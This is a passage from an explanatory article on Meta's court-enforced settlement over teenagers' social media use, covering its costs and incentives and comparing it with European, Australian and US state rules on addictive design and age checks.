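The judgment's rule for new accounts changes Meta's incentives more. If Meta has not assessed a new user's age after 14 days, it must apply its teenage restrictions to the account, whatever birth date the user gave. Until now, Meta has gained when teenagers claimed to be adults, because their accounts had fewer restrictions. The rule gives it a commercial reason to find out which new users are adults.

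An independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, systems and internal data will check compliance. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations do not bind the company. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents choosing between apps will not be able to use the reports to judge how well the protections work.

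It is too early to measure the results. The interruptions and the feed option are due in late December 2026, the time limits by late February 2027 and the age checks by August. The first set of time restrictions then lasts five years, and the payments continue for ten years.

### What the payments cost Meta

The guaranteed instalments come to about $1.166 billion a year, or $11.66 billion over ten years. Meta must also pay $75 million towards the states' costs and $459 million to settle separate complaints about data it shared with third parties, which brings the guaranteed total to about $12.2 billion. It must pay another $5 billion only if rivals accept similar rules (the adoption trigger), for a maximum of about $17.2 billion. Meta's figure of $18 billion seems to include a separate settlement with Texas for more than $1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social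 media use* (2026) adds that settlement to reach the same total.

Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to $237 billion a year. One guaranteed instalment is 0.49% of that. The table shows how long Meta took to earn the amount of each payment from advertising, at that quarter's average rate.

| Payment | Amount | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, if Meta paid all of it | $6 million | 13 minutes |
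| New Mexico jury's penalty | $375 million | 14 hours |
| New Mexico judge's August order | $567 million | 21 hours |
| One year's guaranteed instalment to the states | $1.17 billion | 43 hours |

Comparing the payments with Meta's total revenue understates their size, because most of that revenue is unrelated to teenagers. If teenagers account for 1% of it, Meta earns $2.4 billion a year from advertising to them, and the instalment equals about half of that. Meta also told investors that it expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion in the third quarter, because accounting rules require it to recognise much of the cost at once.

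The settlement may still have been a good deal for Meta. California's guaranteed share comes to about $39 per resident over ten years. New Mexico, which did not join, won $942 million from the jury and the judge, or about $440 per resident. New Mexico may lose some or all of that on appeal, a risk the settling states avoided. But Meta also avoided the risk of similar per-resident awards in states with far more people. *Meta Stares Down Trillion-Dollar Threat as Landmark Social Media Trial Begins* (Mekelburg, 2026) reported a possible trillion-dollar cost on the day the states' trial began. A court would be unlikely to impose the full amount, which would require 200 million violations at $5,000 each.

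Since the instalments are now fixed, Meta's next decision depends on costs that it can still avoid. A protective change pays for itself when:

fall in the probability of liability × size of the award > revenue lost

Suppose a change cuts teenagers' use by 10% and costs Meta $240 million a year. If the company faces a possible $10 billion award, the change is worth making if it reduces the chance of that award by more than 2.4 percentage points in a year. The $240 million is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out revenue lost later if teenagers who never form an Instagram habit use it less as adults.

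The settlement covers only the states' own claims, so individuals and school districts can still sue, and the possible awards remain large. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, as Kaley did, the total would be $18 billion. If they settled for an average of $100,000, the total would be $300 million, little more than the annual cost of the protective change in the example. The outcome of the Los Angeles appeals will therefore affect Meta's incentives far more than the $6 million at stake would on its own.

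Claims Journal reports that in October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. This was the largest penalty of the year, and it did not concern teenagers' feeds. Meta said it would appeal. The penalty equals 38 days of the company's advertising revenue at the second quarter's rate. Misleading statements have so far cost Meta more in court than addictive design has.

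### European rules on addictive design

European regulators can act on the features that Biedscheid left alone. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to minors' well-being. The European Commission enforces the Act against those platforms and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

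In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the law. It suggested phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks and changing the recommender system. TikTok rejected the findings. On 10 July, according to PPC Land, the Commission issued further preliminary findings on addictive design, again citing infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. In April it had also provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram were failing to keep out children under 13.

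Preliminary findings set out the Commission's case, and a company can answer them or offer changes before any final decision. A fine of 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue would be about $12 billion, roughly what the company guaranteed the American states over ten years. Actual fines may be much smaller. The Commission's first fine under this law, against X in December 2025, was €120 million and did not concern minors.

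The same law reduces what a young person's attention is worth. Platforms may not use personal profiles to target advertisements when they know with reasonable certainty that a user is a minor. Advertisers usually pay less for untargeted impressions, so a platform loses less when a minor spends less time on it. But the rule gives platforms an incentive not to know who is a minor, as YouTube's worries about its age estimates show.

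### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and several other services to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, even if their parents consent. Courts can fine a company up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reported in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so many must have been duplicate or inactive accounts. In a survey the regulator published in March, about seven in ten parents whose child under 16 had used Instagram, TikTok or Snapchat before the ban said the child still had an account. The regulator then began investigating whether five of the largest platforms had broken the law.

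Both results can be true, because a child who loses one account can open another with a false birth date or keep one that the platform has wrongly classed as an adult's. Neither figure measures whether children slept more or felt better. The law also applies to accounts, not viewing, so a 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without signing in, but without any of the protections YouTube gives to users it knows are teenagers.

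An industry-wide rule largely removes companies' fear of losing teenagers to an unrestricted rival, at least among the services it covers. The A$49.5 million fine does less to make each company enforce the rule well, since Meta earns that much from advertising in little more than an hour. A platform that removes every under-16 loses those users now and perhaps when they are older too, while one that makes a plausible but mediocre effort may keep most of them. The threat of repeated fines or a stricter law has to supply the rest of the incentive.

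### American state feed laws

Several American states have passed laws that apply to every large platform, but the companies have challenged most of them in court. California's 2024 law bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed", one that selects posts using information about the user, unless a parent agrees. It also restricts notifications at night and during school hours. At first the law applied only when a platform knew a user was a minor, but from January 2027 platforms must take reasonable steps to determine users' ages.

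NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued to stop the law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the feed rules stand while the case continued, partly because a recommender system may or may not express the company's views, depending on how it works. But the court blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default, ruling that this restricted speech based on its content. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own challenges. The Oakland settlement now requires Meta to hide the counts in California anyway. It can do so because a company can agree to a restriction that the state might not be able to impose by law. Meta did not agree to the New Mexico judge's order to hide them, so the speech ruling gives it another possible ground for appeal.

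New York passed a similar feed law in 2024, but platforms do not have to comply until 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. Draft rules published in September 2025 set out how companies might check ages. Virginia went further and set a default limit of one hour a day per app for under-16s from January 2026. NetChoice sued, and a federal judge blocked enforcement early that year on free-speech grounds.

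If these laws survived court challenges, they would change incentives more than a fine for past conduct, because they also apply to Meta's rivals and a platform cannot avoid them simply by improving its warnings. Litigation can delay protection even when a state eventually wins, and a 14-year-old at the start of a four-year case is an adult by the time it ends.

### Moving age checks to app stores

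The companies have also lobbied over who should check ages. Meta wants Apple and Google to verify a user's age in their app stores and obtain a parent's approval before a teenager downloads an app. In its account of the Oakland settlement, Meta commits to keep campaigning for such laws. Utah passed the first in March 2025, and Texas followed within months. A federal judge blocked the Texas law that December, likening it to making every bookshop check its customers' ages at the door.

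The proposal would let a parent enter a child's age once, when setting up the phone, so that dozens of apps would not each need a face scan or an identity document. It would also make it harder for Meta to claim that it did not know a user was 13. But Apple and Google would bear much of the cost and take the blame for many mistakes, which is part of why the proposal appeals to Meta.

Google's director of privacy policy objected in June 2025 that app-store age checks would give millions of developers detailed data about users' ages and would miss people who used a desktop computer or an app already on their phone. Google has its own reasons for not wanting to run the checks, but both points are sound. A child who opens Instagram in a web browser, for example, never visits an app store. The Oakland judgment is a reasonable compromise because it requires Meta to use reliable age signals from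 Apple and Google but keeps Meta responsible for its own checks.

California has passed a law requiring a less intrusive kind of age check. From 2027, whoever sets up a child's device will enter an age, and the device will send apps only the user's age group. No one has to show a document, so a child who sets up their own phone can still enter a false age.

Companies have disagreed about broader legislation. Snap, X and Microsoft supported the Kids Online Safety Act, while NetChoice opposed it. The US Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it before that Congress ended. A company may prefer regulation to the current lawsuits if it expects a law to hurt its rivals more, or if it wants one national rule instead of separate state rules.

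### Free speech, privacy and parents' choices

The free-speech objection has a strong basis in American law. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that children also have First Amendment rights. In 2024 the Court indicated that a platform expresses itself when it arranges posts according to its own standards, but left open whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Real feeds usually combine the two. A platform might rank posts by predicted watch time, which conveys little about what the company thinks, but also penalise untrustworthy news, which reflects an editorial judgement.

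The objection is stronger against some rules than others. If notifications are silenced at midnight, a teenager can still read everything in the morning. A non-personalised feed leaves every post available to anyone who searches for it or follows its author. But a two-hour limit blocks the whole feed for the rest of the day, including news and political debate, and a ban on accounts stops young people from replying. Night-time rules also have the best evidence behind them, because lost sleep is one of the better-established harms.

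Age checks affect adults too, because a platform cannot identify minors without assessing everyone. Some adults will have to submit a face scan or an identity document to keep an ordinary account, and this data can be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. Some of those users had submitted the documents to appeal decisions about their age.

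The Oakland judgment reduces this risk by requiring Meta to delete data it collected solely for age checks once it no longer needs them, but some risk remains because someone has to handle the data first. Estimating age from behaviour avoids the need for documents but requires the company to analyse what people do, and Meta will also use phone numbers, email addresses and device identifiers to find teenagers' other accounts. The loss of privacy is easier to justify when a rule has a large benefit, so it is hard to justify for a rule that most teenagers can evade.

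Parents have reason to object to rules that override their decisions, and also to rules that rely on parental supervision. Australian parents cannot allow a sensible 15-year-old to keep an Instagram account. Under the Oakland judgment, American parents can lift Meta's limits but must choose whether the change lasts a day, a week, 30 days or until someone reverses it. But a teenager with a neglectful parent may get no supervision, and one with a hostile parent may lose access to support. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies too much on parental controls and should have confronted the default algorithms.

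A protective default with a parental override seems better than either extreme for most features. It protects children whose families never open the settings and lets other families make exceptions. However, those exceptions can affect other households. If half the parents in a class lift the two-hour limit, the other half will face pressure from their children every evening to do the same.
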